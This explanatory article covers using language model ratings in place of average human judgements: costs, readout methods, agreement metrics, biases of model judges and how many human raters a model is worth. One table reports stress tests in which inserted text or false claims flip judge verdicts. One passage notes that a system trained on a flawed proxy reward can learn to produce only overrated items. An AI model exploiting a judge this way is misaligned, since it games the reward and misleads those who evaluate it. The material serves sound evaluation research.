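# Using language model ratings in place of average human judgements

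## What is being replaced, and why

A large language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model rating is a score, label or preference that such a model gives when asked to judge an item, such as a document, the outcome of a negotiation or an idea for an experiment. Researchers and engineers use model ratings in place of the average rating, which is the mean of the answers that people in a stated group, the target population, would give. They do this because asking those people is often too slow or too expensive.

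In search research, the number of human judgements needed grows quickly. Since 1991 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test search systems on a shared collection of documents. To score the systems, somebody has to judge which documents are relevant. At the eighth conference, 129 systems searched on 50 topics, and the organisers pooled the systems' highest-ranked documents, which left more than 86,000 to read. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) reports that the reading took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000. That is about 30 seconds and 17 cents a document. Soboroff (2024), of NIST, writes in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that one search task usually takes six contractors two to four weeks, and that they also need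 training, supervision and software.

### What a rating costs

Many projects need preference labels, where a person sees two answers from a chatbot and marks the better one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that labelling a pair takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes and costs $0.10 to $0.70, with fewer than 20 annotators producing 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At that pace, labelling a pool the size of TREC's would take 29 to 43 weeks.

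Several authors have compared what people and models cost for the same job. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared the cost of labelling summaries of Reddit posts with GPT-4 and with Google's paid labelling service. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, priced the preference data that developers use to train chatbots. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid six German speakers to mark hostility to immigrants in TikTok comments, then used GPT-5.2 to label a larger pool that included the same comments. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives order-of-magnitude prices for 2026.

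| Source | What the rater judges | Human price | Model price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Two chatbot answers | $1.30 | $0.010 | about 130 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Two summaries | $1.30 | $0.019 | about 67 |
| Hakimi and colleagues | One comment | $0.083 | $0.001 | about 80 |
| Lambert | Preference data in general | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 | over 100 |

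These figures are rough. Banerjee and colleagues based their cost for human ratings on wages paid in another project, and their model cost includes writing the conversation as well as judging it. Still, the cost gap between human and model ratings grew from about tenfold in 2023 to close to a hundredfold by 2026.

An expensive model can cost more than human assessors. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) lists prices from $0.00002 to $0.28 per prediction. At the highest price, judging TREC's 86,000 documents would cost about $24,000, more than the human assessors cost at the wages of the time. Quoted prices can also understate the cost of both human and model labels. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers nominally cost $41 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay everyone and kept only some of the answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.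 The price of a commercial model should not be treated as the true cost of its labels either, according to the same paper, since running a model on a university's own cluster would have cost more.

Models have a clearer advantage in speed. People in that study needed one to two hours per 100 examples and could work about eight hours a day, while a model takes seconds to minutes per item and can run 24 hours a day. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) reports that at Microsoft's Bing, GPT-4 had ten times the throughput of ordinary crowd workers at a twentieth of the cost.

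With $1,000, Banerjee and colleagues could afford 769 human preference pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. At every budget where they trained on both, the synthetic data did at least as well. Human data overtook it only at $13,000, and then only on chatbot answers and for two of the three models they trained. However, another language model judged the results. This is a mild case of circularity, the use of the same or a similar model both to build a system and to judge it. As a check, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons per task themselves, and the model agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other.

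Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while model data has the opposite. Averaging over many people cancels much of the noise, but asking one model many times does not reduce its bias. Banerjee and colleagues put each pair of chatbot answers to their labelling model 32 times and found that, on average, 92% of the votes matched the majority. They point out that this consistency does not imply that the model reflects human preferences.

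### From crowd workers to prompted models

Researchers were looking for cheaper raters well before language models. Around 2010, search researchers began replacing trained assessors with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Quality fell, and Faggioli and colleagues recall that the field had to develop methods to control it. Researchers who train agents instead taught a program to predict human ratings. In an early system called TAMER, people scored an agent's actions and the program learned a reward model from the scores. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose between clips of an agent playing Atari games. OpenAI applied the same idea to language with InstructGPT in 2022, and then to ChatGPT. All of these reward models needed human labels to learn from. Prompting removes that requirement, because someone can describe the judgement in words and the model answers.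 In 2022 the AI company Anthropic used a language model to choose between answers in the light of written principles, a method it named Constitutional AI. Bing began using language model labels late that year. By 2023, *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was using GPT-3 as a source of reward, and *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) was using language models to pick interesting tasks for an agent.

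### Why no formula does the job

Desirability is how good or bad people would find an outcome or a piece of behaviour, and it is hard to specify in full. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a device that makes any specified outcome more likely. Its owner, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Adding conditions still leaves gaps, because the owner also cares about her health, her state of mind and the family dog, and a full specification would have to cover everything he cares about. In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky adds that the argument is about how complex human values are and sets no limit on what a machine could predict about them. Model ratings depend on that distinction,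 because nobody has to write the full specification by hand if a model trained on human writing already approximates it.

The same difficulty arises in much smaller problems. Kwon and colleagues wanted an agent that negotiated in a "versatile" way, but there is no obvious equation for versatility.

Relevance is how useful a document is for a particular search need. TREC's assessors ask themselves whether they would use the document in a report on the topic, though they never write the report. Soboroff objects to replacing their judgements with a formula, arguing that deciding which documents are relevant is the same problem as retrieving them, so a formula that did it reliably would be the best search engine. Soboroff applies the same argument to language models, saying that anyone who trusts a model's relevance judgements should use it to search. One practical reply is that a model may be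 fast enough to judge a pool of documents but too slow to search a whole collection. Soboroff accepts that this was true in 2024 but regards it as an engineering problem that better hardware will probably solve.

Interestingness is the vaguest of the three. Zhang and colleagues describe it as being worthwhile and sufficiently novel, but concede that both terms are hard to define. Hand-made measures of novelty tend to reward trivial variations, such as learning to collect two pieces of wood, then three, then four.

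The one partial exception is *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026), which measured features of theorems, such as the length of the statement and the range of subfields the proof draws on, and fitted weights to them. The weighted sum predicted which theorems mathematicians single out about as well as a language model that could read the proof, except on curated lists of famous results, where the model did better. So a formula can work in a field where everything is explicit, but this one summarises human judgement and can't do without it, because its weights came from thousands of choices that mathematicians had already made.

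### What the ratings are for

A rating can serve as a reward, which a developer uses to train a system to behave in ways that score higher. A reward that estimates what people want is called a proxy reward. Ratings can also produce a ranking, which people use to choose what to keep, such as which of a thousand candidate ideas a researcher will read. Or they can provide a measurement to report, such as the share of queries that a search engine answers well. Any of the judgements can serve any of these purposes, and developers often use the same labels to score a search engine and to train one.

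Different errors matter for different uses of the ratings. If a model rates every item exactly one point too high, the ranking stays the same but the reported mean is off by a point. If the model is accurate except on a handful of strange items, which it rates far too high, the reported mean hardly changes, but a system trained on the ratings may learn to produce little other than those items.

### Whose answer counts

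An average rating is one target among several, and a model can hit one while missing another.

One user's wishes can be very different from the average. Kwon and colleagues tested their method on the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. One of their simulated users refuses anything under 30% and another refuses anything under 60%. A rule based on the average threshold of 45% would refuse a 40% offer that the first user would accept, and accept a 50% offer that the second would refuse. In search, too, the aim is often to match one person's judgement. Thomas and colleagues treat the label the searcher would give as correct, so outside labellers who disagree are mistaken. If those labellers consistently fail to see that searchers want to reach one particular website, hiring more of them does not help.

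An expert's verdict can also differ from the crowd's. Hakimi and colleagues had a specialist relabel 120 of their comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The specialist agreed with the crowd majority on 88% of them. On the other 14, the majority's label counts as an error if the aim is to match the specialist rather than the crowd.

People's opinions don't determine whether a checkable claim is true. Faggioli and colleagues give the example of the query "do lemons cure cancer?" A page that recommends lemons as a cure is on topic but wrong, however many readers like it. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and code, developers can reward correctness directly and don't need ratings.

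### Measuring agreement and order

The simplest way to compare two sets of ratings is by their means and spreads. Suppose four people rate one idea 3, 3, 3, 3 and another 1, 1, 5, 5. Both means are 3, but the standard deviations are 0 and 2. A model that answers 3 every time matches both means but does not reflect the disagreement over the second idea. Distributional fidelity means how closely a model's answers match human ratings in spread as well as mean.

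Inter-annotator agreement is how far independent raters agree beyond chance. For two raters the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so the same raw agreement can give very different values. Suppose two people label 100 documents and agree on 80. If each calls 50 relevant, chance alone would give 50% agreement, so κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If each calls 90 relevant, chance would give 82%, and κ falls to −0.11, slightly worse than chance. In Banerjee and colleagues' check, the two human annotators reached a κ of 0.58 on chatbot answers and only 0.21 on summaries.

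Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for larger groups of raters and allows for missing labels. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, so raters who disagree half as much as expected by chance score 0.5. Hakimi and colleagues' annotators scored between 0.43 and 0.49.

Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. When Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) collected labels on restaurant reviews for *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, two annotators misread the guidelines in the same way. Both marked every aspect that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral", so they would agree perfectly on those aspects.

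Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For the rankings A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs match and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Rankings can be much more stable than the labels they are based on. Thomas and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors who labelled the same TREC documents. They also cite an experiment on another collection in which changing the assessors barely altered the ranking of 33 search runs. Tau was 0.94, so about 16 of the 528 pairs swapped order.

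When items fall into two classes, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. For example, if two relevant documents score 0.9 and 0.4, and three irrelevant ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the relevant document scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. In Gangloff's study, the weighted features scored 0.78 at picking out the theorems that contributors to a mathematical library had marked as main results. A language model that saw only the statements scored 0.76. Combining the two gave 0.81, so each carried some information that the other lacked.

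## How a rating is obtained from a language model

To get a rating from a language model, a researcher describes the item in text, says whose judgement they want, chooses a scale or a pairwise comparison, queries the model, turns its output into a rating, and combines the ratings if there are several. The rule for turning the output into a rating is called the readout. Changing any of these steps can change the item's rating.

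### Describing the item and the raters

The description has to contain whatever the judgement depends on, because the model receives nothing else. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) used a model to mark answers to questions about videos. The model was not given the videos, so it could only compare each answer with a written reference answer.

The simplest way to specify the target population is to tell the model to answer as a member of it, which researchers call giving it a persona. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tested this on several tasks, including predicting how likely Democrats and Republicans were to read each of 235 books. Given only a persona, the models overestimated how likely Democrats were to read the books. On average they predicted that 25% would be "very likely" to read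 a given book and 13% "very unlikely", when the real figures were 12% and 33%. Showing the models how the group had answered five similar questions reduced this error, and across all the tasks it improved the predictions of every model except GPT-3.5. So a researcher who has some human answers should probably include a few in the prompt.

### Choosing a scale or a comparison

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of scale by having twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Both groups could give fractional scores on every scale, so only the range differed. The researchers compared the students' and models' mean scores using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher, even if the rankings match.

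Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The order differed for some tasks. The 0–10 scale did best for open-ended chatbot answers (0.570, against 0.517 for 0–5), and 0–100 did best for judging how similar two sentences are. Each task had only 25 items, so those differences could be noise, but Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that the best range varied with the model and the dataset. A 0–5 scale is therefore a sensible default, but it is worth checking on the task at hand.

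A model's scores on different scales aren't interchangeable. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores to a common range and measured how well they agreed across scales. Agreement averaged 0.958 on moral choices but only 0.740 on chatbot answers.

The alternative to a scale is to show the model two items and ask which is better. This takes more queries: 30 items make 435 pairs, or 870 queries if the model sees each pair in both orders. The usual way to turn the preferences into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a score θ and assumes that

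P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_a − θ_b))

If A beats B 75% of the time, the gap between their scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the gap between A and C is about 2.2, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time. With many items, a program finds the scores that make the observed preferences most probable. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. The scores therefore rank the items and show how far apart they are, but they don't show whether people would rate the best item 5 out of 5 or 2 out of 5.

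Comparing two answers directly seems to work better than scoring each one separately only when the model is capable. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested models on RewardBench, a set of paired answers where the preferred one is known. GPT-4o picked the preferred answer 90.5% of the time when it compared the two directly and 88.0% when it scored them separately. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate scores, picking the preferred answer 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for direct comparison.

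### Reading out the answer

A language model writes text in small units called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt asks for a score from 1 to 5, each of the five digits gets a probability. The simplest way to obtain a rating is to take the most likely digit. Another is to take the probability-weighted mean, which multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results.

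| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely score | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Item B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 3.4 |

Both items have a top answer of 3, so the first readout gives them the same rating, while the mean gives A a higher one. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general point that the top answer can't separate two items whose probabilities peak at the same score, but the mean often can.

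Wang and colleagues compared the mean score with the most likely score in 120 combinations of model, prompt and test set, and the mean was more accurate in 92. Most of the difference came from ties. When GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 9, the most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean was higher for the correct response in 72% of those. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues also found that readouts using the probabilities usually beat the most likely score.

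The mean adds little if the model puts almost all the probability on one score. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) found this in models that rated summaries, and flattened the probabilities by raising a setting called the temperature. The method divides the logarithm of each probability by the temperature, then converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. At the paper's temperature of 10, a split of 99% to 1% becomes about 61% to 39%.

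Asking the model to reason before it answers also narrows the spread. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o scored answers separately, a brief explanation beforehand cut the standard deviation of its scores from about 10% of the scale to 4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, explaining first lowered the accuracy of the mean from 79.3% to 72.7%. Whether models should reason first is still unsettled. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that step-by-step reasoning made most of the models it tested more accurate, and Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt per setting, with models from 2024.

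Many researchers can't use the mean directly because they never see the probabilities. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models from nine providers, most of which did not expose them. The usual substitute is to ask the same question many times and average the answers. The model has to draw each answer at random according to its probabilities, since a model that always gives its most likely answer will repeat the same one. Distinguishing items with similar means also takes many samples. With ten answers for each item in the table, A's average would fail to come out ahead about one time in five, but with a hundred it would almost always come out ahead.

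### Asking for the distribution in words

A model can also state the whole distribution of answers, for example by writing that 25% of people would choose option A and 45% option C. Meister and colleagues used survey questions to compare this method with reading the token probabilities and with asking the model to write out 30 answers in a row as if it were 30 people. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real shares for each option. If people split 50–50 and the model predicts 80–20, the error is 0.3.

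| Readout | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution stated in words | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| 30 answers in a row | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| Token probabilities, temperature adjusted | 0.273 | 0.469 |

Giving every option an equal probability would have scored 0.363, which is better than the raw token probabilities did. The same problem appeared in a simpler test, in which the researchers told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities were far from the stated odds, although it could state the odds correctly in words and produced roughly the right mix of heads and tails in a run of 30 flips.

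They also asked crowd workers to guess how the same groups had answered, on two of the three sets of questions. The workers' error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 when it stated the distribution in words. Doing better than the workers doesn't show that GPT-4's estimates are good enough to replace a survey, because people are known to be bad at guessing the views of the other political party. Newer models may do better, but the test shows how much the readout method alone can change how accurate a model's estimates appear.

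These results are compatible with the success of the weighted mean. Wang and colleagues tested whether the mean puts two items in the right order, which it can do even if the probabilities are spread very differently from human answers. The probabilities describe what the model is likely to write next, so a probability of 95% on one score doesn't mean that 95% of people would give it. The weighted mean is a good choice for ranking items, but asking the model to state the distribution in words is a better way to find out how divided people are.

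### Combining several answers

Models often favour the item in a particular position, so developers usually show each pair in both orders. They can then record the winner each time and call a tie if the winners differ, but this discards how strongly the model preferred each item. Suppose a model gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. This method would call a tie, although A's average chance is 65%. Wang and colleagues reported that averaging the probabilities before picking a winner raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1% when the model compared pairs and could also answer "equal".

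Researchers can also combine different models. Liu and colleagues pooled the score probabilities of several models, using weights that depended on the item. Across 16 combinations of task and models, pooling improved the rank correlation in 12 and raised it by an average of 0.039 over the best single model.

### Order, length, wording and examples

Norman and colleagues measured position bias on 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers. They defined it as the distance between 50% and the share of wins that went to the answer shown first. The bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models were generally less biased, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, still had a bias of 8.3 points. Qwen 3 8B was the most biased even though it gave almost identical verdicts every time.

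The same model can favour the first-shown item on one task and the second-shown item on another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first-shown answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where it compared summaries in both orders, it chose the second-shown summary both times in 273 cases and the first-shown summary both times in 27. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the counts were 794 and 1, even though Norman and colleagues had measured a bias of only 4.1 points for that model on chatbot answers. A published figure for a model is therefore a poor guide to its bias on a new task. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is largest when the items are close in quality. It also grows with the number of items. With three or four options, most of the 2024 models that Ye and colleagues tested kept their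 choice less than half the time after a reshuffle.

Evidence on whether length affects the verdict is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict, at most 0.010 for any of the 21 models, but they used one prompt and ordinary answers. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse answer became longer and the better one shorter. They made similar changes to formatting, order and the surrounding text, then counted how many previously correct verdicts became wrong.

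| Change | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answer is longer | 11% | 31% | 13% | 41% |
| Worse answer has nicer formatting | 22% | 14% | 12% | 22% |
| Worse answer comes first | 10% | 9% | 25% | 46% |
| Prompt claims that most people prefer the worse answer | 20% | 9% | 23% | 22% |
| "Wait, wait, wait" appears before the worse answer | 12% | 9% | 9% | 7% |

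These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less affected by length. But a low correlation between length and rating on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee that length has no effect.

The last two rows of the table show that text outside the items can also change a verdict, and so can the phrasing of the question. The survey describes maths problems where using a word such as "more" or "less" in the question made models more likely to give that word as the answer, although the logic of the question was the same. In Motif, a method for training game-playing agents, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning led to different behaviour in the trained agent.

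Examples in the prompt can also shift the ratings. Ahmad and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B four marked examples and varied how many were marked "yes", while keeping the answers to be judged the same. They compared the model's verdicts with a consensus based on two human annotators.

| Examples marked "yes" | Accepted by model, first dataset | Accepted by model, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
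| 2 of 4 (two sets of examples) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Mostly positive examples raised the acceptance rate by 29.5 and 19.5 points over the human figure, while mostly negative ones had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that the model was already inclined to accept, as models also tend to be when they judge documents in search, and that positive examples strengthened this tendency. They tested only one mostly positive set, which also had a different mix of questions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. In a separate test with only one example, changing that example moved the measured accuracy between 53% and 71%, although the model writing the answers also saw it. Balancing the examples and averaging over several sets is an easy precaution.

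### Why removing a length preference can backfire

If a model favours long answers, an obvious fix is to estimate how strong the preference is and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons alone can't provide that estimate. They start from the Bradley-Terry model with two extra terms:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ))

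Here a is the item shown first, x is 1 for a long item and 0 for a short one, c is the strength of the model's preference for length, and κ is its preference for whichever item comes first. Suppose that, after allowing for order, a model prefers a long answer to a short one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1. The long answer may be better by 1, with no length bias (c = 0), or the two may be equally good, with c = 1. Both explanations predict the same verdicts. Comparing the answers with other items doesn't help, because any change in c can be cancelled by changing the θ of every long item. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real comparisons and found that making the sets up to 26 times larger gave no information about c. Order bias is easier to deal with, because the same pair can be shown in both orders.

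Programs that estimate c must make an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. They then treat any tendency for long items to win as bias. But if people also prefer longer items, that preference is part of the average human rating, and subtracting it makes the estimate worse. For example, in SummEval, a collection of summaries scored by people, longer summaries tended to get higher scores. The ratings identified 52% of the best summaries before correcting for length and 43% after. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, the share fell from 58% to 52%.

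Correcting for length and formatting works well when people don't share the model's preference for them. LLMBar includes pairs in which the worse answer is designed to look attractive. In one group of these pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, while the human labels favoured it only 13% of the time. The correction raised agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%, though the researchers used human labels to fit it. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length reached between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

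One way to measure c properly is to have the model rate a short and a long version of the same content. The difference between the ratings shows how much the model favours length, but not whether people do too. If readers also prefer the longer version, the model is right to rate it higher.

Xu and colleagues propose collecting a few trusted comparisons and correcting a model's scores only if the corrected scores agree with those comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. These labels can come from a stronger model, but if the aim is to estimate an average human rating, they should come from the target population. With ten or more labels, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 trials, although the trials reused 60 sets of items, so the true rate could be as high as 6%. Many useful corrections also failed the test, with only 34% passing with 10 labels and 59% with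 40. Researchers can also use human labels to correct the mean statistically, without identifying which bias caused the error.

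## What it takes to match the average person

A model's ratings can match people's in four ways: they can rank the items in the same order, give each item the same average, show the same spread of answers to each item, or predict each person's rating. The use determines which of these is needed.

| Use | What has to match | An error that does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the 20 best of 1,000 ideas | Order, especially near the top | Every rating is a point too high |
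| Keeping every document rated above 3.5 | Average ratings near the cut-off | A very poor document scores 1.5 instead of 1 |
| Reporting how satisfied people are overall | The average across all items | Errors on single items that cancel out |
| Finding the items that divide people | Spread of answers | The right mix of answers comes from the wrong people |
| Predicting what one customer will choose | That customer's answer | Errors about other customers |

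Suppose people's average ratings of three documents are 2.5, 3.2 and 4.0, and a model rates them 3.5, 4.2 and 5.0. The model ranks the documents in the same order as people do, but a cut-off of 3.4 would keep only one document under people's ratings and all three under the model's.

Matching human ratings in one respect is weak evidence that a model matches them in another. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) give an example in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, where a model's predictions for an item are shuffled among the people it was simulating. The average and spread stay the same, but the predictions now belong to the wrong people.

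A model can also put items in nearly the same order as people do but get their levels wrong. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers used GPT-3.5's answers to test questions to estimate how hard each question was. The order of difficulty was close to the order for real examinees, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 means an identical order). Yet the typical error was 1.90 on a scale where the real difficulties ran only from −2 to 2. Language models learn to give correct answers, so questions are usually easier for them than for people.

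A better prompt can reduce that kind of error. Zhou and colleagues had models simulate 536 pupils answering 15 fraction problems. When the prompt said nothing about the pupils, Gemini 3.0 Flash's rank correlation was 0.24. When each prompt listed randomly chosen skills that the simulated pupil had and had not mastered, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the typical error fell from 6.31 to 1.30. This was the largest improvement among the eight model set-ups they tried.

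### The arithmetic of a panel

If the aim is to estimate average ratings, it helps to ask how many people a researcher would need to do as well as the model. Suppose people's ratings of an item vary around its average with variance s². If a researcher picks n people at random and averages their ratings, the expected squared error is s²/n. Write t² for the model's mean squared error. The panel and the model are equally accurate when s²/n = t², so the model is worth

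n = s² / t²

raters. With s = 1 and t = 0.5, that is 1 / 0.25 = 4 raters. If the model's typical error halves to 0.25, it is worth 16. But it is also worth 16 if its error stays at 0.5 and people disagree twice as much (s = 2). So a model can be worth many raters because it is accurate or because single raters are a poor guide to the average.

The formula treats every kind of error alike. It equates a model that rates each item exactly 0.5 too high with a panel of four raters, even though the model ranks the items perfectly and a panel of four people would rarely do so. A researcher who needs a ranking should therefore compare how well the model and panels of different sizes order the items.

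Measuring t is also difficult in practice because nobody knows the true average. Researchers compare the model with a panel, whose average has its own error. If that error is unrelated to the model's, the two squared errors add. With s = 1 and a panel of ten people, a model with a true squared error of 0.25 will appear to have a squared error of 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35, so it will seem to be worth about three raters instead of four.

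Noise in the reference panel also lowers correlations. A panel's reliability is the share of the variation in its average ratings that comes from real differences between items. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) points out that if reliability is 0.8, even a perfect model can reach a correlation of only √0.8, or about 0.89. It recommends starting with 12 raters and calculating the reliability of their ratings, since the number needed depends on how well raters agree.

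### Why asking again does not help much

Part of a model's error changes from query to query, and part is the same every time. Write b² for the mean square of the repeated part and v for the variance of the changing part. After averaging q queries, the squared error is

t² = b² + v/q

If b = 0.4 and v = 0.09, with s = 1 as before, one query gives 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, so the model is worth four raters. Ten queries give 0.169, or 5.9 raters. A million queries would still leave 0.16, or 6.25 raters. A random sample from the target population has no such repeated error, so its average keeps getting closer to the true average as more people answer.

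Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, show how repeated queries can mislead a researcher. In their example, 40% of people would answer yes to a question, but 60% of simulated respondents do. After 10 simulated answers, an ordinary 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 90%. That is too wide to be informative, but it includes the true 40%. After 1,000 answers, the interval would narrow to between 57% and 63% and exclude the true value.

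Asking different models works better, although they also share errors. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models. As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so a high correlation puts a low ceiling on what any number of models can add. Several papers have measured ρ for models that judge which answer is right or better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) put the same questions to one model repeatedly, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) combined ten open-weight models, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) combined nine models. The last column of the table applies the formula to their correlations.

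| Panel | Error correlation | Worth in independent models | Ceiling for a panel of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Qwen3 model, asked repeatedly | 0.94–0.97 | | 1.03–1.06 |
| A MiniMax model, asked repeatedly | 0.66–0.71 | | 1.4–1.5 |
| Ten open-weight models | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The unit here is one independent model, which may be worth more or less than one person. In the nine-model panel, all nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. Had their errors been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Unanimous agreement among models is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that using a different model family, prompt style or training seed did not get rid of the shared errors.

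In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings also correlated better with the group's average than those of 29 of the 36 participants. Averaging ratings from several models helped only modestly, while adding more people helped a lot.

### How many people a model has been worth

In *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Trott (2024) measured how many people's ratings must be averaged to match published ratings of English words significantly better than GPT-4 does. Trott recruited new participants to rate the same words, averaged the ratings of random groups of one, two, three or more, and compared each group's average with the published one.

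| What people rated | GPT-4's rank correlation | Average participant's | People needed to beat GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How related two uses of a word are | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 |
| How concrete a word is | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3 |
| How much a word resembles its meaning | 0.60 | 0.37 | 5 to 8 |
| How positive or negative a word is | 0.75 | 0.55 | 11 |

The number of people needed to match GPT-4 depends on the ratio in the formula. GPT-4's correlation was lowest for how much a word resembles its meaning, but matching it took more people there than on relatedness, because individual participants did so much worse. The table also shows that a small group can beat a model that beats most individuals. On concreteness, GPT-4 did better than about 70% of participants, but three people together did better than GPT-4. The number also depends on the statistic. With an ordinary correlation instead of a rank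 correlation, no group that Trott tested beat GPT-4 on the positive-or-negative ratings.

Newer models can predict some average judgements very well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5 predicted how socially appropriate people would find 555 everyday scenarios. Its ratings explained 89% of the variation in people's average ratings (a correlation of about 0.94).

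Huang and colleagues estimated how many people each of eight models was worth when simulating survey respondents. They took questions with known human answers and built a confidence interval from the first k simulated answers to each, then found the largest k at which the intervals still contained the human average on nearly all the questions. They widened the intervals to allow for the model's bias and adjusted k to match. On 385 questions about Americans' opinions, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people, the most of any model. GPT-3.5 Turbo came third, ahead of the much newer GPT-5 mini. On 412 maths questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, every model was worth about 20 pupils or fewer. These numbers aren't comparable with Trott's, which come from correlations and so aren't affected by a constant shift in a model's ratings. Both studies show that a model's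 worth on one task is a poor guide to its worth on another.

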